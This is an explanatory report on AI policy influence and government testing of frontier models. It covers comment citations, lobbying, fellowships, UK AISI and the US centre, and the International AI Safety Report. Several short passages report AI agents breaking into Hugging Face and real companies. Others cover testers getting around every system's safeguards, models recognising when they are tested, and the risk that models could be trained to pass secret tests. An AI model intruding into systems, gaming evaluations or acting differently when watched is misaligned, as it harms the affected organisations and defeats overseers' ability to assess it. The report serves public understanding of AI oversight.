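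Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression model that holds length constant and allows for differences between organisations and between dockets. A business comment of typical length is expected to contain about 4.0 citations, and the model multiplies this number by a ratio for each other type of commenter. The ratio for universities is 2.40, so a university comment of the same length should contain about 4.0 × 2.40 = 9.6 citations.

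| Commenter | Ratio to business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The true university ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.74 to 3.32. The model can't reliably rank universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations against one another, but all four cited clearly more than businesses did. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a company could match the number of citations in a typical university comment by writing twice as much.

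Different groups of commenters also cited different kinds of evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, although the associations often represent the same firms.

Of the research articles that commenters cited, 41.9% were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. All types of commenters cited preprints at similar rates after adjusting for comment length and differences between organisations. Of the preprints, 43.5% had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, though some were too recent to have completed peer review. Agencies would miss much of the latest AI research if they ignored preprints, but using them requires staff who can judge a paper without help from reviewers.

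Self-citation was common, but 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of it. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure comes from only 117 citations. Self-citation isn't necessarily a fault, since the group that ran the most relevant experiment ought to mention it.

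### Whether companies capture regulators through comments

Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone lead to information capture, because businesses cite less than most other commenters. If companies were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, they should cite more of it than others. The study also weakens companies' calls for evidence-based policy, which featured in California's debate, because these companies supply little published evidence themselves.

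But a citation count misses some of the most valuable information a company has. A developer can describe unpublished test results or estimate what a rule would cost it without citing anything. The regulator might rely on these claims even though outsiders would struggle to check them.

The study's controls also remove some of the evidence of information capture. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defined information capture by volume, counting letters, calls, meetings and memoranda as well as comments. Holding length constant makes sense for comparing how well commenters support their arguments, but it cannot show whether companies send too much. Removing appended reports probably matters less, because only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and most of the extras were duplicates or background material.

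The study may also make industry look less well documented than it is, because it counts trade associations separately from firms. A firm can send a short comment of its own and leave the legal argument to its association. The sample may be narrower than it appears. One regression table covers all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, so 14 of the 40 dockets seem to have contributed no comments.

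The study does not measure what regulators did with the evidence, a limitation it acknowledges. Many of the proposals and requests had not led to any regulation, so there was no outcome to measure. Its description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", Pielke's term for those who set out a range of policy options, is also doubtful, because a group can cite fifty sources in support of a single policy.

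Research on other federal rules suggests that comments have a modest effect. In a study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to a comment. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court, and that they often mention well-resourced groups whose suggestions they reject.

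*DOCKET* (2026) arrives at a similar figure by a different method. A language model compared 1,000 comments with the matching provisions of proposed and final rules. In 13.8% of cases the final rule adopted wording from the comment, and in another 15.8% the agency addressed the concern in its own words. It rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. In the remaining 35.0%, the comment and the rule shared a topic but showed no sign of influence. The final rule adopted commenters' wording more often, in 26% of cases, for provisions that the agency had added after the proposal.

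Even these successes may overstate what comments achieve, because an agency can revise a rule for other reasons. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) tracked each duty imposed in 36 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69.0% of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Among duties within the same rulemaking, however, the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect, and most revisions concerned duties that no commenter had mentioned.

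If comments seldom change rules, they are also a poor tool for regulatory capture. That would support the conclusion of Tran and colleagues, but for a reason their own data cannot provide. However, Tran and colleagues also cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, who found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so companies may influence rules without citing much evidence. The 2026 study establishes only that businesses do not dominate the cited evidence in long comments on AI.

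### Lobbying and election money

Companies can also pay lobbyists to talk to officials and legislators. A lobbyist can reach an agency before it publishes a proposal, when changes are easiest to make. Interest groups can ask for meetings at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major draft rules. Federal law requires lobbyists to report their income or spending, the topics they worked on and the institutions they contacted. They don't have to report what they said or what evidence they showed.

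Spending on AI lobbying has grown quickly, and Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

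The watchdog group POGO calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, so only part of Meta's spending concerned AI.

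Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, which gives companies many reasons to lobby. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter lobbying on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The company's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials from the White House and the Commerce Department.

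Election spending is even larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Some of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and some went to groups that do not disclose their donors.

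Anthropic is among the donors and wants a federal agency that could block dangerous releases, so Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for secure AI, went too far when he told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation. The companies partly offset each other's influence on whether to regulate. They agree more on matters such as legal liability, where a rule would cost all of them money.

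Spending figures measure effort, and a company with good access may not need to spend much. Zuckerberg was reportedly able to pitch the September 2026 accord to President Trump over dinner. There was no docket where a university researcher with doubts about the draft could submit comments.

### Testimony in Congress

Congressional committees choose their witnesses. A witness usually submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and then answers questions. Unlike an agency that receives comments on a proposed rule, a committee has no duty to respond to their testimony.

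The best-known hearings on frontier AI began in a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified alongside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. In July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In September the subcommittee's Democratic and Republican leaders published a framework that included licensing, but Congress has not enacted it.

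Tran and colleagues write that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in testimony, as it does in lobbying and the media. Three of the six witnesses at these two hearings came from companies and three from academia. Two hearings are too few to test the claim, and counting witnesses doesn't measure how much attention each one received. Altman's appearance drew worldwide coverage partly because he ran the company behind ChatGPT. He could also describe plans that no academic had seen.

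### Fellowships and who pays for them

A policy fellow works inside the office that drafts a bill or advises on a rule, often for a year or more, so she may have more influence than a witness. Fellowships also give congressional offices expertise in machine learning that few of them can afford to hire.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs one of the main fellowship programmes for AI. It trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and helps them find full-time posts in the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. The programme offers its 2027 class one to two years of funding, according to the call for applications that Rutgers posted. It had more than 85 fellows and alumni by the time of the previous year's call, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

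Most of the dispute is about Horizon's funding. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was also an early backer of OpenAI, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. The foundation had already supported fellows directly, listing 15 people in its first class, all working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

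Tim Stretton of POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows work on policies in which their funder has a stake. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him as saying the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon replied that the fellowship was not meant to pursue particular policy goals.

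Stretton describes the funder as the AI industry, which is only partly fair. The funder, Open Philanthropy, is a foundation that has paid for much of the research on AI's dangers, and many of the policies it favours would constrain AI companies. But its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so the foundation was not disinterested.

Horizon's reply does not fully answer the objection. A foundation can influence policy without giving a fellow any instructions, because it decides which problems deserve a specialist. If it pays for experts on biological weapons and loss of control but not on discrimination or labour, congressional offices will hear more about the first two. The effect can outlast the fellowship. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge tells potential donors that everyone who had completed the programme stayed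 in policy or public service. This is a success if the aim is to give government more technical staff, but it also means the first funder's priorities can still affect who advises the government years later.

The think tank RAND, which has hosted Horizon fellows, is a more direct example of influence. Its head, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. According to the Washington Examiner, he told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of that month. Matheny had reason to stress his organisation's importance, but no comparable claim has emerged about a public comment.

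David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, makes the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy's money bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). His evidence is a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap, including their media and their recent experience of economic growth. Sacks is a venture capitalist who has long favoured light regulation.

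Horizon could reduce the conflict by taking money from a wider range of funders and keeping fellows away from decisions that affect a funder's investments. Congress could go further by paying for the specialists itself. It used to have its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding the office in 1995.

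## Government testing institutes and outside evaluators

Governments can also hire their own technical experts. Britain and the United States both announced institutes for testing frontier AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. Nonprofits such as METR do similar work without government backing. All these testers depend on companies for access to the models. In September 2026, the White House tried to decide which government would get access to American models first.

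### How a company and a tester work together

Pre-deployment testing usually starts with an agreement. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after release, though no law required them to. The companies got expert help finding flaws and could tell customers that a government had examined their products.

The simplest form of access lets testers question a model for a few days or weeks before its public release. This shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on. Testers need a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. Knowing how the safeguards work helps testers find weak points in them. When UK AISI tested the biological safeguards on OpenAI's products in 2025, OpenAI switched off some protections for the testers and explained how others worked. AISI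 sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

The institutes mostly examine abilities that could threaten national security. In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. Soon afterwards they jointly tested OpenAI's o1.

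Developers need to see the results early so they can fix the problems. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Computer Weekly that AISI works with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used". A government institute can also brief ministers and intelligence agencies on findings that would be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model. METR has no ministers to brief, so its influence depends more on what it can publish.

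A tester who sees more confidential information may have less freedom to write about it. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. The disclosure was useful, but readers cannot check whether the approval process changed the report.

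The company decides whether to release the model, whatever the testers find. Neither the British nor the American institute can block a release, and a good result from either does not certify that the model is safe.

### The British and American institutes compared

UK AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, took a broad view of AI's dangers, including the concentration of unaccountable power as well as threats to public safety and international security. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said in a statement to MPs that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on, and that other parts of his department would deal with bias and discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

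The narrower remit lets AISI concentrate on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, where it can draw on secret government knowledge, but other bodies must cover what it leaves out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of AI's harms and that no single body coordinates them.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, put the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British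 counterpart's.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A much smaller team |
| Power to demand access to a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Public reports | Research, some test results and a report on trends | Halted by August 2026 |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Permanent | Acting director |

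The difference in funding matters because both institutes compete with AI companies for the same engineers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, attributes AISI's achievements to its access to talent and to companies' voluntary cooperation. The American centre has had much less access to talent, although most of the leading developers are American.

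Neither institute can force developers to cooperate. The United States came closest to requiring cooperation under President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which made developers of the largest models report their own safety test results to the Commerce Department. The European Commission, by contrast, can now require developers to let it evaluate a model.

In December 2025 AISI also published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that AISI's testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they examined, though finding a general method was taking them much longer. Protection also varied between companies, which customers would be unlikely to learn from the companies themselves. A report on two years of trends helps governments plan, but it comes too late to affect any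 particular release.

The American centre also used to publish evaluations, including a critical one of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It stopped publishing them in 2026, as the White House was creating a new testing programme.

### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government early access to frontier models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes months of infighting within the administration before the order. An earlier draft would have given the government much more time to review each model.

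In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu explains how the process is supposed to work:

1. A small group of national security agencies develops classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model meets the classified threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
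3. A developer that takes part in the programme gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The early release could give power companies and banks time to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The order also shifts influence away from the Commerce Department's small testing centre, because the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models the programme covers.

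Companies began taking part quickly. Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that by 24 June OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them. In early July officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks and timelines for new releases, and who should get access to the models in the United States and abroad.

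The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that the framework is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity. It is therefore of little help to a government worried about biological weapons or a model that deceives its developers without hacking anything. The focus on hacking was timely, though, because AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier.

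Tucker (2026) reported that month in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of the framework's details remained confidential. In September CBS News reported that the framework was still hidden.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train models to pass them, and detailed questions about cyberattacks might help an attacker. These reasons apply less to the procedures around them. The government could explain what happens after a worrying result, or how it chooses trusted partners, without revealing any tests.

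Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu also criticizes the lack of public criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and a company that does not get it cannot tell whether it fell short of a standard or lacked the right connections.

She proposes that NIST publish the criteria for partners and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But they already work for the national security agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would protect the process better from company pressure than from government pressure.

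### The American centre moves closer to the White House

In April 2026 the administration hired a new director for the Commerce Department's testing centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

In August members of Congress started asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a stronger tester for selfish reasons, since a respected federal centre would strengthen the argument against separate state rules, and the company would get better advice about its own models.

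By November, officials at the centre had a new, informal duty to report to a White House office. Two former officials told the Associated Press about the arrangement anonymously, to protect people who still worked there. When asked about the centre, the White House pointed to its new task force on "super intelligence" and to a report on AI's risks that the president had commissioned from his science advisers.

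Some people think the arrangement could help. A centre with a tiny budget and no permanent head has little influence in Washington, and an official close to the president could get it more money or make other agencies pay attention to its findings. A warning about a dangerous model would also more quickly reach the people who could act on it.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. A report that a company's model was unsafe would also be evidence against the president's policy of letting companies police themselves. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in this field.

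So far there is more evidence of the new arrangement's drawbacks than of its benefits. The centre still has the same $10 million, and the public sees less of its work than a year ago. But the centre's reports had stopped by August, before the arrangement became public, so they may have stopped because the centre was already too weak to keep publishing, and not because it reports to the White House.

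Publishing test results would do a lot to settle the dispute. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, answers to the president like CAISI does, but it publishes its results. If CAISI published its findings on each model within a fixed time after release, and gave a reason whenever it withheld something for security, political interference would be easier to spot.

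### The request to test in America first

In late September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason, that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

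A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and every additional group with access adds some risk of a leak, which is a practical reason to limit access. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so both countries gain when skilled testers find problems early. Britain's AISI also has far more money than the American centre, although the NSA has more resources than either.

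A short delay could also leave AISI no time to test a model before release. If the American review took the full 30 days and the company released the model straight afterwards, British testers would get it no earlier than paying customers. They could still study it, but the developer could not fix what they found before release.

The companies did not object, according to the Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The White House request may therefore not explain all of the lost access.

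The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). By then the British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to Butcher (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

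The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but it showed how little protects the arrangement. A request from the White House was enough for at least one company to quickly restrict a partner it had worked with for years. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* had reported a warning from MPs that summer about relying on allies for access to critical technology. The MPs were concerned about British users of AI, but the people testing it were vulnerable in the same way.

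### The gaps that British MPs found

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and what duty companies had to report such incidents.

Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

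The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began examining regulation in October. At its first hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order was useful because the companies had to respond to evidence from people who knew their internal practices.

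The committee, whose members come from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It named ten gaps in British law and policy. Several concern what the government can find out:

- It has no legal right to examine a model.
- Nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims.
- Companies do not have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
- They do not have to report serious incidents.
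- Employees who raise concerns have too little protection.

The other gaps concern what the government can do with such information. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and it has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Its controls on how companies train, contain and internally use their models are too weak. Its safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, and its means of redress for injured people are also too weak.

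The lack of a right of access matters most for AISI because its other work depends on access. The committee praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The American request had just shown that access before release was not guaranteed.

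A legal right of access for AISI would give a company a reason to resist an informal White House request to turn it away, because doing so would break British law. Without that right, a company that refuses access loses some goodwill. If the US government turned its request into a binding order, however, the company might have to choose between the two countries' laws. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain's main leverage over them would be access to its market. A company could respond by releasing its best models in Britain later, or not at all.

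Compulsion could also damage the cooperation between companies and AISI that it is meant to protect. A company that has to hand over a model may provide only what the law requires, whereas AISI has benefited from confidential explanations and special versions of models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. It proposes making the institute independent and leaving regulation to others.

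This is a good argument for separating the two jobs, but the case for a legal right still stands. Parliament could give a minister or a regulator the power to demand a model and let AISI run the tests. AISI could still work informally with companies that cooperated, and the power would matter mainly for those that did not. The committee already wants scientists to inform decisions about which risks are acceptable, and the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to make them.

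The committee suggests combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, since it does not think one new statute would solve everything. It has also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure such a convention.

### The government's reply

Governments normally have two months to reply formally to a select committee's report. On 23 September, before the report appeared, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither promised a bill nor ruled one out.

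Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further when Byrne and other committee chairs questioned him in Parliament on 30 November, calling for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Byrne says in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister had picked up many of the principles in the committee's report. The principle of human control does not by itself give AISI the right to examine a model, so the committee's most practical demand remains unanswered.

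Burnham, the head of government, also read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before, and said he would publish it that afternoon. In it, AISI's scientists warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far it would go.

The American centre made no comparable public contribution that autumn. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a private group, addressed the same subject by proposing that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group can publish freely but lacks a government tester's access to the models.

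### What company researchers may tell an evaluator

Evaluators need help from a company's researchers as well as access to its model. The researchers know which test results surprised them, where the monitoring failed and what an odd line in a log probably means. Outsiders investigating an accident rely on them to explain what happened. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI made it less clear how freely such researchers can talk.

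OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

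Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

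OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called their conduct a breach of trust. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not explain what they had done.

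Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information was shared and whether OpenAI's rules allowed it. The company may have a sound case, because investigating a break-in involves details that could help another attacker, and permission to talk to an evaluator does not cover everything an employee knows. But if OpenAI's rules were as clear as it says, it could have explained which kind of rule the researchers broke.

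The researchers also complained that what OpenAI had told staff and the public about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. This complaint does not depend on who is right. If employees see a colleague lose his job over contact with METR and don't know what he did wrong, they have good reason to say less at the next meeting. METR could then learn less even if its formal access stayed the same.

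California's new whistleblower protections cover reports to the authorities and within the company, so they would probably not protect an employee who talks to a private evaluator in the ordinary course of work. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Such monitors will face the same difficulty, as will the external auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord.

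Companies could reduce the problem by settling the rules before an investigation starts. The contract with the evaluator could specify which subjects staff may discuss freely, which need approval, and who can quickly settle doubtful cases. It could also protect employees who follow those rules in good faith, and let the evaluator report publicly if the company stops its staff from answering. OpenAI could still punish leaks, but employees would know in advance what counted as a leak.

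## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, which came out on 3 February 2026. Governments use the report as a common reference on the science, but it is not allowed to recommend policies. The United States did not back the 2026 edition.

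### Who writes it and who decides

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the governments present agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the report the following February.

Under the report's rules, the chair, Bengio, decides the scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on the text. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, most of them from universities, research institutes and nonprofits.

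Outside specialists check early drafts. The senior advisers, who include Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, then read a consolidated draft, as do an advisory panel, companies and civil society groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company is listed as a reviewer for 2026.

About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate one member of the advisory panel. Some nominees are officials, others are academics, and Japan's works for Sony. They give only technical feedback and cannot veto any of the report's text.

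The secretariat is based in UK AISI and includes staff from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. It helps recruit the writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow.

Under the rules, the report must stay neutral on policy. Its writers can describe how well a safeguard works but cannot tell governments to require it.

### How the writers choose sources and record disagreement

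AI research moves faster than journals can review it, so the report's writers may use high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. The interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), defines a high-quality source as one that makes an original contribution, treats earlier work and possible objections fairly, explains its methods and their limits, and has influenced other scientists. The last criterion is the most doubtful, because a new paper with an important warning has not had time to influence anyone.

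Much of the report's evidence comes from AI companies. Its reference lists mark a source with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or most of its authors work for one. The asterisk warns readers about possible bias, but often there is no independent study to cite instead.

When experts in the wider field disagree, as they do about the pace of future progress, the writers describe the range of views. If panel members disagree with the text, Bengio and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone can accept. If they can't find it, Bengio decides, and the dissenting member can add an objection in a footnote or appendix.

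Bengio's interim report records only two objections, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the tone too negative and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and the use of human rights assessments before companies deploy a system. The other 31 members may have agreed with the text or preferred not to object in public.

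### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

| Publication | Date | Contributors or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts; for the Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts; for the Paris summit |
| First key update | October 2025 | Capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
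| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 experts; for the summit in India |

Hemmadi called the interim report "the world's highest-stakes literature review" in *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) said the project had accomplished a great deal in a short time, and argued that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action.

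The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was already behind the latest AI results when it was published. The writing ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model. The model did much better than its predecessors in programming and scientific reasoning, and it passed a milestone in abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had improved since his colleagues wrote their risk assessments.

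A yearly report could not keep up with AI development, so the team added two shorter updates in autumn 2025, starting with *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025). The updates shorten the delay, but some remains. The 2026 edition includes only evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover the AI agents that broke into real organisations' systems in summer 2026.

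The 2026 edition also gives policymakers more help in thinking about the future, including forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030. The scenarios range from stagnation to faster AI progress than today's, so officials can prepare for several outcomes without waiting for experts to agree on one.

### How the finding on biological weapons changed

In May 2024 the report found "no strong evidence" that existing AI systems could help people develop weapons, including biological ones. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than an internet search did. In January 2025, Bengio wrote in his note on o3 that AI's earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of biological and cyber risks.

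The 2026 edition has a very different emphasis. Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

The burden of proof shifted between the 2024 and 2026 reports. The 2024 report found little evidence of danger, while the 2026 report said that developers had looked for evidence of safety and had not found enough. Both statements could be true of the same model, so the change does not prove that a novice with a chatbot can now make a weapon. The 2026 report also says it is still hard to tell how much practical obstacles hold novices back. Part of the new evidence is the developers' own caution, which rests on tests that outsiders can only partly check.

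The finding on loss of control changed much less. Both the 2024 and 2026 editions say that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control for good. The 2026 edition adds that systems are improving in relevant skills, such as working autonomously, and more often recognise when someone is testing them.

### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries, including Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia, nominated panel members for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on the list, although Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the interim report and the first full one.

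Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so the administration may have objected to international bodies in general rather than to anything in the text.

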